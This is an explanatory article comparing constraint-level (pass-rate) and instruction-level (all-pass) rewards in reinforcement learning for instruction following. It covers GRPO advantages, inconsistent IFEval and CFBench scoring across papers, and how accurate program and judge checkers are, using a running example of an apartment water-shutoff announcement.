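# Constraint-level and instruction-level rewards in reinforcement learning for instruction following

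## What constraints, instructions and rewards are

Instruction following is a language model's ability to write text that meets the requirements in a user's request. Most requests contain several requirements, or constraints, such as a length, a layout and a tone, and a response often meets only some of them. Developers train this ability partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a checking procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A constraint-level reward combines separate results for each requirement, so a response gets credit for partial success. An instruction-level reward scores the response against the request as a whole and usually gives no credit to a response that misses any requirement.

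Researchers disagree about whether constraint-level or instruction-level rewards produce better models. Part of the disagreement is hard to settle because they use the same words for different things, and because test scores with the same name do not always measure the same thing.

### An example instruction

Suppose the manager of an apartment building gives a model this request:

> Tell the residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Use fewer than 60 words. Include exactly three bullet points. Use the word "plumber". Keep the tone friendly. Write so that a ten-year-old can follow it.

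The instruction is the whole request, which consists of a task (announce the shut-off) and five constraints, each of which someone could check separately. Five is a realistic number, since the training set that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built for *VERIF*, a method for checking constraints during training, averages 6.2 constraints per instruction.

The limits on words and bullet points and the required keyword are hard constraints, which a short program can check. For the word limit, one line of code splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces. The friendly tone and the ten-year-old reader are soft constraints, because checking them requires judging meaning. Training setups usually check soft constraints with a judge, a second language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets them. "Checker" refers to either the program or the judge.

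The distinction between hard and soft constraints is practical and can shift. Peng and colleagues call format a hard constraint when they describe their method but count it as soft in their data statistics, because a short program cannot easily verify some layouts, such as a required hierarchy of sections.

Suppose Response A opens with "Hello neighbours!", says in 30 simple words that a plumber is coming, and puts the times and a tip about filling a jug into three bullets. Response B has the same three bullets and equally simple words, but it opens with "Listen up" and ends by telling residents not to call the office to complain.

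| Constraint | Kind | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 60 words | hard | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly three bullet points | hard | 1 | 1 |
| Contains "plumber" | hard | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly tone | soft | 1 | 0 |
| A ten-year-old can follow it | soft | 1 | 1 |
| **Pass-rate reward** | | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| **All-pass reward** | | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows follow from two short formulas. Write $r_k$ for the result on constraint $k$, with 1 for satisfied and 0 for violated, and let $n$ be the number of constraints. The pass-rate reward is the mean of the results, and the all-pass reward is their product:

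$$R_{\text{pass-rate}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{all-pass}} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

The all-pass reward is a product, so a single zero makes the whole reward zero, as happens with Response B. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives both formulas and the usual complaint about each, that the all-pass reward is sparse and that the pass-rate reward leaves unclear which constraints failed.

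### Checking and combining are separate choices

Two design decisions hide behind the phrase "constraint-level or instruction-level", and it is easy to run them together.

Constraints can be checked together or separately. The choice hardly matters for hard constraints, since the programs run one by one anyway. For soft constraints, joint judging gives the judge the friendly tone and the ten-year-old reader in one prompt, while separate judging uses one prompt for each. Separate judging takes more calls to the judge, and judges are slow. Peng and colleagues chose joint judging to save time, and in one of their training runs computing the rewards still took about 80% of each step. The choice also affects the number of false passes, which are violated constraints that the checker marks as satisfied.

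The other decision is how to turn the results into one number. Here the all-pass and pass-rate rewards are two options among several.

If a check gives one result per constraint, either reward can be computed. In the table above, for example, both bottom rows come from the same five results. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines its reward as a product of binary results, one per constraint, so an all-pass reward does not imply that a judge assessed all the constraints together. If a judge reads all the soft constraints at once and returns a single yes or no, the pass rate cannot be recovered from that answer. But the prompt can ask the judge for a list of results instead.

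Published methods also mix the options:

- Peng and colleagues compute one all-pass score for the hard constraints by program and one for the soft constraints by joint judging, then average the two. Response B would earn 0.5: full marks for the hard half and none for the soft half. It would still earn 0.5 if it failed on both tone and readability.
- Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, check each constraint separately and take the mean. For soft constraints they use a small trained classifier that returns a probability instead of a yes or no. If it gave Response B 0.3 for tone and 0.9 for readability, the reward would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.9)/5 = 0.84.

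Neither reward is purely constraint-level or purely instruction-level. The *VERIF* reward gives partial credit, but only in two portions. The other reward is a mean over constraints, like the pass-rate reward, but a violated constraint can still add to it. An experiment that switches from judging constraints separately and averaging the scores to judging them jointly with a single verdict changes both the judging and the scoring, so it cannot show which change caused a difference in the trained model.

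### From a reward to a change in the model

The papers discussed here call their approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The idea had its first big successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. In instruction following there is usually no single correct answer, since countless announcements would satisfy the building manager, but checking a response against the constraints is enough to produce a reward without anyone writing a model answer. The term "verifiable" fits less well when a judge handles the soft constraints, because the reward then depends on how accurate the judge is.

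Most of these papers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Zeng and colleagues set it out in an appendix. For each instruction, the model writes a group of responses, and the checkers give each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

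$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result is the advantage of response $i$. Training makes the words of that response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is larger when the advantage has a larger magnitude.

If a group of four responses to the water announcement satisfy five, four, three and two constraints, their pass-rate rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the response that satisfies four constraints more likely only because the group's mean is below 0.8. In a better group, with a mean above 0.8, training would make the same response with the same reward less likely.

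The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network, but the outcome for each response then depends on the other responses in its group. Groups are small. Ren and colleagues sample 5 responses per instruction, Zeng and colleagues 8, and Peng and colleagues 16. To keep updates modest, GRPO clips any change that would move a word's probability too far in one step and penalizes the model for drifting away from a fixed reference copy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues use a related algorithm called Reinforce++.

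### IFEval: hard constraints, checked by programs

To find out if training worked, researchers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test instructions. The most common benchmark for hard constraints is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts for it using 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words, numbers of bullet points, JSON output and a ban on commas. They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited the prompts by hand.

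Even these checks can be wrong. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain sentence, and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two versions of every score. The strict version checks the response unchanged. The loose version also checks it without asterisks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes, and accepts the constraint if any of the eight variants passes. The loose version accepts some good responses that the strict version rejects, but it also accepts some bad ones. For example, a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

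They also measure accuracy in two ways. They call a single constraint an "instruction" and the whole request a "prompt", so their instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the model satisfied, and their prompt-level accuracy is the share of requests in which it satisfied every constraint. These terms are easy to confuse because other authors use "instruction-level" to refer to the whole request.

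| Authors | Share of constraints satisfied | Share of requests with every constraint satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues (IFEval) | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues | constraint-level accuracy | instruction-level accuracy |
| Ren and colleagues | constraint following rate | instruction satisfaction rate (on CFBench) |

Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.57% of single constraints and 76.89% of whole requests. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S satisfied 55.76% and 43.07%. The single-constraint scores are called "instruction-level", so someone who takes that term in its usual sense, as referring to the whole request, would mistake the higher score for the stricter one.

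Some papers average the scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the mean of all four IFEval accuracies (strict and loose, each by constraint and by request). For GPT-4 that mean would be 81.3, which combines shares of constraints with shares of requests and so can't be read as either.

### CFBench: mixed constraints, checked by a judge

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the soft constraints that IFEval leaves out. It contains 1,000 Chinese instructions, half from real-life scenarios and half from standard language-processing tasks, split into an easy and a hard set of 500 each. Each instruction has 4.24 constraints on average, drawn from ten categories that include content, style, format, role-play situations and contradictory demands. Each instruction also comes with a checklist. The judge, GPT-4o, receives the instruction, a reference answer, the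 response and the complete checklist in one prompt, and returns a 0 or a 1 for every item. It also judges word counts. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a later benchmark for models that also read images, contrasts this reliance on a judge with IFEval's executable checks.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compute three scores from the checklist:

- The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the pass rate of each response, averaged over all instructions.
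- The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of instructions with every constraint satisfied, so it averages the all-pass result.
- The priority satisfaction rate (PSR) depends on which requirements annotators marked as primary. A response that misses a primary requirement gets 0. Otherwise its score is 0.5 plus half the share of secondary requirements it meets, and it counts as a success if that score exceeds 0.8.

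Suppose the word limit in the running example is primary and the other four constraints are secondary. Response B misses one secondary constraint, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 and counts as a success under PSR. It adds 0.8 to the CSR average and nothing to the ISR.

GPT-4o satisfied 88.6% of constraints (CSR) but only 65.3% of instructions (ISR). Most of this gap arises because an instruction is satisfied only when all its constraints are. If four constraints each held independently with probability 0.886, all four would hold about 62% of the time. The gap is smaller on IFEval because its prompts have fewer constraints.

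### Why CFBench scores from different papers cannot be compared

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small open-weight model from Alibaba that many training papers use as a starting point or a baseline. Four of them report its CFBench score before any further training:

| Authors | CFBench score | Metric they name | CFBench judge | IFEval, whole requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | 44.0 | ISR | not stated | 72.5 |
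| Ren and colleagues | 47.0 | ISR | not stated | 73.9 (loose) |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues | 57.5 | all constraints satisfied | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.6 |
| Peng and colleagues | 74.0 | ISR | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 71.5 (strict), 74.1 (loose) |

The four papers' IFEval scores (right-hand column), which are computed by programs, are within three points of each other, but their CFBench scores differ by thirty. So the model is very probably the same, and the difference comes from how each group ran or scored CFBench.

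The choice of judge may well explain why the 57.5 is higher than the 44.0 and the 47.0. Zhang, Yao and colleagues define their metric exactly as the ISR, but they used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and averaged five runs. A more lenient judge would raise the score, though this explanation can't be confirmed without knowing which judges produced the other two scores.

The 74.0 is harder to explain as an ISR. In the original results of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the highest ISR among more than 50 models was 69.9, from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the direct predecessor of the model in question, had an ISR of 39.1 and a CSR of 75.8. Ren and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself scored 47.0 by whole instructions and 80.0 by single constraints. The 74.0 is much closer to the constraint-level scores.

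Other models show the same pattern. Peng and colleagues report a CFBench score of 72.0 for the 8B model they trained with *VERIF*, and Ren and colleagues report 41.0 for the same model, although both report 87.1 on IFEval under loose scoring. Across the eight models that appear in both papers, CFBench scores range from 62 to 80 in the *VERIF* results and from 25 to 68 in the results of Ren and colleagues. A constraint-level rate narrows the range of scores like this because weak models still satisfy many single constraints. Using only the easy set would also raise the scores, but it would not narrow their range. On the easy set of the original benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ISR of 30.0 and GPT-4o had 86.8.

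The most likely reading is that the *VERIF* figures labeled ISR are a constraint-level rate, or something close to one, but Peng and colleagues do not describe how they computed them. In three of the four papers, nearly all the instruction-level CFBench scores are whole numbers, which 1,000 test items would rarely produce. The three groups may have rounded to two digits or tested on a subset of about a hundred items, but none of them mentions doing either.

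Scores can still be compared within one paper, provided every model was scored the same way, but gains cannot be compared across papers. Training with *VERIF* raised one model's score from 63.0 to 72.0, and the method of Ren and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 47.0 to 52.0. If the two scales differ, as they seem to, these numbers don't show which improvement was larger.

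## What each reward tells the training algorithm

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same instruction. The all-pass and pass-rate rewards are computed from the same list of zeros and ones, but they don't preserve the same differences between responses. Most arguments for and against each reward follow from which differences it preserves.

### Groups with no full success

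Suppose a model meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, and success on one constraint has no bearing on success on another. A response then meets all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The chance that none of eight responses does so is (1 − 0.168)⁸, about 23%. The figures get worse quickly as constraints are added:

| Constraints | Chance that one response meets all | Groups of 8 with no full success | Groups of 16 with no full success |
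| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.168 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 80% | 63% |

In a group with no full success, every all-pass reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the advantage formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same thing happens when every response in the group succeeds. People call the all-pass reward sparse for this reason. These groups also waste computation, because the model has to write the responses before anyone knows that they are useless. Some training setups sample extra groups and discard those whose rewards are all equal, but *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a training method for visual Sudoku puzzles, points out that generating the discarded groups still takes as much computation.

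Under the same assumptions, the pass-rate reward almost always provides a training signal. It provides none only when all eight responses meet the same number of constraints, which happens in about one group in 2,700 when there are five constraints.

Real groups are much less varied than this. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) took a 4B model they had not yet trained and sampled 16 responses to each of 988 prompts with one to five constraints. The all-pass reward gave a signal in 17.7% of the groups. In another 17.4%, every response met every constraint, so there was nothing left to learn, and in the remaining 65% or so, no response met every constraint. The pass-rate reward gave a signal in 47.7% of all groups.

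Their figures also allow a rough check on the independence assumption. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the model satisfied 56.1% of the instructions that had one constraint, 18.5% of those with three and 3.7% of those with five. If each constraint independently had a 56.1% chance, the last two figures would be similar, at 17.7% and 5.6%. But if every attempt at every prompt had those odds, only about 8% of the groups of 16 would contain no full success, and the measured share was 65%. The two measurements use different prompts and sampling settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model probably meets the same constraints consistently on some prompts and misses them consistently on others. Multiplying success rates therefore gives a fair estimate of the average score but badly underestimates how often a group is uniform, under both rewards.

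The model can still improve on an instruction whose group gives no training signal, though. The calculation treats each instruction as if the model learned it alone, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice with bullet points on one prompt can help on another where every attempt failed.

### Ties and trades under the pass-rate reward

The pass-rate reward avoids much of the silence by counting, and a count does not record which constraints a response met. Yamashita and colleagues illustrate the problem with three result vectors, (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,0,0). Applied to three drafts of the water announcement and three of its constraints, they look like this:

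| | Under 60 words | Three bullets | "Plumber" | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | Advantage from pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | +1.41 |
| Draft 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.71 |
| Draft 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.71 |

Drafts 2 and 3 get the same reward, although they satisfy none of the same constraints. Draft 1 gets a higher reward than Draft 2, although Draft 2 satisfies the "plumber" constraint, the only one Draft 1 misses. As a result, training makes Draft 2 less likely, even though it is the only response in the group that shows the model how to satisfy that constraint.

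One of these comparisons is beyond dispute. Draft 1 does everything Draft 3 does and also has the three bullets. Yamashita and colleagues use the standard name for this relation, Pareto dominance: one response dominates another if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Draft 1 dominates Draft 3. Neither of them dominates Draft 2, and Draft 2 dominates neither. The all-pass reward misses the one clear improvement in the group, while the pass-rate reward picks it up and adds a ranking of Draft 1 over Draft 2 that the checks do not support. (Their own method, POLPO, trains on the dominance comparisons alone.)

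Ranking Draft 1 over Draft 2 makes sense only if constraints are interchangeable, so that two satisfied ones make up for a missing third. Sometimes they are, but the formula doesn't account for how much each constraint matters. A resident reading the announcement may well care more about the word "plumber" than about two formatting requirements, or less. Zhang, Yao and colleagues worry that preferring the higher score in such cases could teach a model to neglect certain constraints. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this "constraint neglect" in *RVPO*, where they explain that when a reward averages several objectives, a gain on one can offset a failure on another. They trained a 7B model on medical questions with a method that standardizes the scores for each criterion and then averages them. On a medical benchmark, its best checkpoints averaged 43.1% for communication quality and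 12.3% for completeness. This gap is consistent with constraint neglect, but completeness may simply be harder to achieve, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the two numbers alone.

The most direct test of whether partial credit helps a model reach a fully correct solution comes from programming. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 392 programming tasks on which none of a model's 16 attempts passed every test, along with a correct solution to each task from a stronger model. They took one small training step on the 16 attempts, then measured whether the correct solution had become more likely. With the all-pass reward, the step is exactly zero. With the pass-rate reward, the step was not zero, but the probability of the correct solution hardly changed. Some attempts raised that probability and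 others lowered it, so their effects nearly cancelled within a group. When Li and colleagues added a reworded correct solution to the group, the correct solution became noticeably more likely under either reward.

The paper traces the cancellation to programs that pass many tests for the wrong reasons. In one task, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and it received a larger advantage than a program with a better approach but a logical error. A language model classified the failed attempts as either needing a small repair or taking the wrong approach. In 225 of the 392 tasks, at least one attempt with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one repairable attempt had a negative one.

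It is unclear how far this applies to instruction following. A program's tests all check the same algorithm, so passing most of them can mean very little if the algorithm is wrong. But if an announcement must have three bullets, a draft that has them has met part of the request, whatever else is wrong with it. Sudoku is closer to programming because one wrong digit makes the whole grid wrong, and *AdaC-GRPO* reports that partial credit reinforced attempts that were right locally but wrong as a whole. Partial credit should be most reliable where a model can fix one violated constraint without breaking others.

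### How much each constraint counts

The formulas also determine which constraint is most worth improving. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a response meets constraint $k$. The expected pass-rate reward is the average of these probabilities. If the constraints are independent, the expected all-pass reward is their product:

$$E[R_{\text{pass-rate}}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \qquad\qquad E[R_{\text{all-pass}}] = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k$$

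The derivative with respect to $p_j$ gives the gain in expected reward from a small improvement on constraint $j$:

$$\frac{\partial E[R_{\text{pass-rate}}]}{\partial p_j} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E[R_{\text{all-pass}}]}{\partial p_j} = \prod_{k \neq j} p_k$$

The pass-rate reward gives every constraint the same weight, whether it is easy or hard. This holds even if the constraints are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Under the all-pass reward, if the constraints are independent, each constraint's weight is the product of the other constraints' success rates. The constraint with the lowest success rate gets the largest weight, because its weight is the only one that doesn't include that low rate as a factor.

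Suppose the model meets four of the announcement's constraints 90% of the time but meets the fifth, readability for a ten-year-old, only 50% of the time. Under the instruction-level reward, the weight on readability is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the weight on each of the others is 0.9³ × 0.5, or 0.36. An extra percentage point on readability therefore raises the expected reward 1.8 times as much as an extra point on the word limit. Under the pass-rate reward, every constraint has a weight of 0.2.

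Two problems weaken this argument for the all-pass reward. First, all of its weights shrink as constraints are added. If each constraint is met 70% of the time, each weight is 0.24 with five constraints and 0.04 with ten. GRPO undoes part of the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with a reward of 0 or 1, the basic REINFORCE algorithm maximizes the probability of success $P$, while GRPO maximizes something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{P}$. That function is steep when $P$ is near zero, so rare successes count for more. Multiplying by its slope, $1/(2\sqrt{P(1-P)})$, turns the two weights into 0.32 and 0.12, so going from five constraints to ten shrinks the weight less than threefold instead of sixfold. The slope is the same for every constraint in an instruction, so the hardest one still has the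 largest weight.

These weights are also averages over infinitely many responses, while GRPO samples only eight per group. If only 1% of responses suited a ten-year-old reader, readability would still have a weight of 0.66, far above the other constraints. But only about 5% of groups would contain a response that met all five constraints. In the other 95%, every response would get the same all-pass reward, so the reward would provide no training signal for readability despite its large weight.

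Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* that weighting constraints equally makes a model drift towards the easy ones, which earn the same reward as hard ones and are learned sooner. Their reward is the number of satisfied constraints instead of the fraction, but this makes no difference to GRPO's advantages within a group. They trained a 1.7B model with this reward on prompts with up to five constraints. The model improved consistently on types of constraint it had already handled well. Its results on medium and hard types were erratic, and it barely improved on some types with very low initial accuracy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to both the equal weights and the model's low starting ability on hard constraints. They did not run the same training with an all-pass reward for comparison, so the experiment doesn't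 show how much each contributed.

At the same average pass rate, a model that is uneven across constraints meets all of them less often. Five constraints at 70% have the same average as four at 85% and one at 10%, but the probability of meeting all five is 0.168 in the even case and 0.052 in the uneven one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found this pattern in real responses when they pooled the outputs of 15 models and drew groups of 128 in which the overall share of satisfied constraints stayed at about 68%. Groups whose success rates differed more between constraints had fewer responses that met all of them.

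The derivation assumes that constraints are independent, but those in a real request often affect each other. For example, explaining the shut-off to a ten-year-old may be hard to do within a 60-word limit. If a change makes one more response in a hundred easy enough to follow but pushes one more over the limit, the expected pass rate stays the same. The all-pass rate may rise or fall, depending on whether the newly readable responses meet the other constraints. A weight calculated separately for each constraint can't capture this effect.

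### Same best response, different order below it

If all the constraints can be met at once, both rewards give a 1 to any response that meets them all and less to every other response. The same responses therefore score highest under both rewards, as Yamashita and colleagues note, and the scores differ only for the imperfect responses the model produces while learning.

Trained models don't reach the optimum on which the two rewards agree, so the rewards can still rank models differently. For example, a model that always meets four of five constraints has an expected pass-rate reward of 0.80 and an expected all-pass reward of 0. A model that meets all five in 40% of its responses and only one in the rest has expected rewards of 0.52 and 0.40. Which model is better depends on the use. The first is useless to a program that rejects any output with a formatting error, but a person who will edit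 the draft anyway may well prefer it.

The two rewards also differ when constraints conflict. If the building manager asked for fewer than 60 words and also for the full text of a 200-word safety notice, every response would get an all-pass reward of 0, which gives the training algorithm no basis for preferring one response to another. The pass-rate reward would still be highest for responses that failed one of the two demands and met every other constraint. Which demand they failed would not matter, unless dropping one made the remaining constraints easier to meet. Dataset builders, including IFEval's, usually try to remove contradictory requests, so such conflicts should be rarer in training than in use.

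### What GRPO's normalization adds

Some problems come from the step after the reward, in which GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, describe three ways in which this goes wrong when the reward is a pass rate. The groups below illustrate them for an instruction with five constraints:

| Failure | Rewards in the group | Advantages |
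| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-variance amplification | one 1.0, seven 0.8 | +2.65, seven at −0.38 |
| (for comparison) | one 1.0, seven 0.0 | +2.65, seven at −0.38 |
| Mean-centering blindness | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| (for comparison) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.0, 0.0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Zero-variance collapse | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Low-variance amplification means that a small difference in reward produces a large advantage. The best response beats the others by one constraint in the table's first group and by five in the comparison group, but the advantages are identical because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. This is worse when the one-constraint gap is a checker's mistake, because an equally large update then favors a response that was no better than the others. The all-pass reward has no small differences to amplify, because two responses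 get different rewards only when one passes every constraint and the other doesn't. A checker's mistake can create that difference too.

Mean-centering blindness is the loss of the absolute reward level when the group's mean is subtracted. A response that meets four of five constraints gets −1 in a good group, and a response that meets one of five gets +1 in a bad group. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues object that this hides which prompts need correction, but the objection is only partly convincing. The absolute level doesn't help determine which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Without it, though, a prompt on which the model fails nearly every constraint gets no more weight in training than one it has almost mastered.

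Zero-variance collapse under the pass-rate reward occurs when every response in a group gets the same reward, so the group gives the training algorithm no signal. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues describe it as arising when all responses satisfy the same constraints, but it also arises when they satisfy the same number of constraints. For example, two responses with the results (1,1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1,1) both score 0.6, even though they differ on four constraints. Yamashita and colleagues found that, among groups where there was still something to learn, about 42% gave no signal under the pass-rate reward, compared with about 79% under the all-pass reward.

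The three failures don't all have the same fix. More varied responses would help against collapse but would not restore the absolute level. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' method, MDP-GRPO, therefore combines varied sampling, a cap on large advantages, and an advantage measured against a fixed target.

### Both failures in a task small enough to compute

Yamashita and colleagues also built a task that shows both rewards failing, based on the beginner's programming exercise FizzBuzz. For each number, the program must print "Fizz" if the number is divisible only by 3, "Buzz" if only by 5, "FizzBuzz" if by both, and the number itself otherwise.

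The learner is a table of probabilities, not a language model, and it fills three slots in a ready-made program. Each slot pairs a divisor, from 2 up to some maximum, with "Fizz", "Buzz" or "FizzBuzz". Given a number, the program prints the word from the first slot whose divisor divides it evenly. Each number from 1 to 60 is a separate check. A correct program must put 15 and "FizzBuzz" in the first slot, followed by the rules for 3 and 5 in either order. Only these two programs are correct, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a correct program after every update.

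Each run trained with GRPO on 512,000 programs, in groups of eight, and counted as successful once that probability reached 0.9. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds. Some runs replaced the usual pair of divisors with 3 and 7 or with 3 and 11.

| Divisors | Largest divisor allowed | Chance that the first program is correct | Successful runs, all-pass | Successful runs, pass-rate |
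| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 1 in 37,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 30 | 1 in 329,000 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 11 | 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The results in the all-pass column are almost entirely due to sparse reward. The learner guesses at random until it finds a correct program. A random guess is correct 1 time in 2.8 million, so a run of 512,000 guesses has about a 17% chance of finding at least one correct program. The all-pass reward worked when the search space was small enough for the learner to find correct programs by chance, and in the smallest space it worked in every run.

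The pass-rate reward failed differently, most clearly with the divisors 3 and 11. After 153,600 programs, the learner passed an average of 98.07% of the checks across the five runs, but its probability of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%. Only 33 is divisible by both 3 and 11 between 1 and 60, so a program that ignores the "FizzBuzz" rule can still pass 59 of the 60 checks, or 98.33%.

The pass rate doesn't show why the remaining step is hard. In a program with the rule for 3 in its first slot and the rule for 11 in its second, adding the rule for 33 in the third slot does nothing, because the rule for 3 applies to that number first. Replacing the rule for 3 in the first slot with the rule for 33 makes the output wrong for 19 other numbers, unless the third slot already holds a spare copy of the rule for 3, and adding that copy earns no reward by itself. The checks do contain enough information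 to solve the task, since POLPO solved it in all five runs. Yamashita and colleagues don't attribute the differences between the three pairs of divisors to the number of overlapping inputs alone, because changing the divisors also changes the other inputs.

The experiment shows that both failures can happen, but gives little evidence of how often they happen in instruction following. The table of probabilities starts from random guessing, whereas a language model usually satisfies every constraint in many instructions before this training, so some of its responses earn the all-pass reward from the start. The 60 checks are also closely related, unlike a word limit and a friendly tone, because one rule decides the result for every multiple of 3. Getting the number 33 wrong loses only a sixtieth of the pass-rate reward, while missing one constraint in the water announcement loses a fifth, twelve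 times as much.

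## How accurately constraints can be checked

The calculations so far assumed that every 0 and 1 was correct, but real checkers make two kinds of mistakes. A false pass marks a violated constraint as satisfied, as a judge would do if it called the announcement that opens with "Listen up" friendly. A wrongful rejection is the reverse. Researchers can measure both before training by collecting responses, having people label which constraints each one meets, and comparing the checker's results with those labels.

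### Programs and judges against expert labels

Zeng and colleagues collected expert labels for responses to 200 instructions, 100 from IFEval to test hard constraints, such as a word count, and 100 from CFBench to test soft ones, such as a friendly tone. The responses came from the base model, before any training. Three experts labeled them blind, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more than chance), was 0.91 on hard constraints and 0.78 on soft ones, so the reference labels themselves are less certain for soft constraints.

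| Checker | Hard: "precision" (%) | Hard: violations caught (%) | Soft: "precision" (%) | Soft: violations caught (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 96.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, joint judging | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, separate judging | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, joint judging | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| QwQ-32B, separate judging | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
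| Qwen3-32B, joint judging | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, separate judging | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, joint judging | 71.5 | 9.2 | 71.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, separate judging | 74.5 | 29.6 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

The "violations caught" columns give what Zeng and colleagues call the recall of false responses. Subtracting one of these figures from 100 gives the rate of false passes.

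They give no formula for "precision". In statistics the word means the share of passed items that deserved to pass. But they also describe the program's 96.0 as a rate of agreement with human judgments, which would make it accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels. The numbers fit accuracy better. If "precision" has its statistical meaning, the program's two scores are possible only if the responses satisfied at least 82% of the hard constraints. Qwen2.5-32B must then have rejected about half of the satisfied constraints while catching only 9% of the violations, which is hard to believe. If "precision" means accuracy, the responses need to have satisfied only 79% or more, which is close to the 79.4% that Peng and colleagues measured for the same base model on all of IFEval.

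Programs are clearly the better checkers for hard constraints, but they still missed 19% of the violations that the experts found, so Zeng and colleagues are generous in calling them a near-perfect ground truth. For instance, a program that counts bullet points by their markers would accept three empty bullets. The sample is also small. If about a fifth of the hard constraints were violated, the recall figures may rest on only a few dozen violations, so differences of a few points mean little.

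Peng and colleagues compared programs and judges on their benchmark, IFBench (an unrelated benchmark has the same name). It pairs each instruction with two responses, and the checker has to pick the one that follows the instruction better.

| Checking method | Worse response violates only hard constraints (%) | Worse response violates only soft constraints (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
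| Programs for everything | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B for everything | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Programs for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

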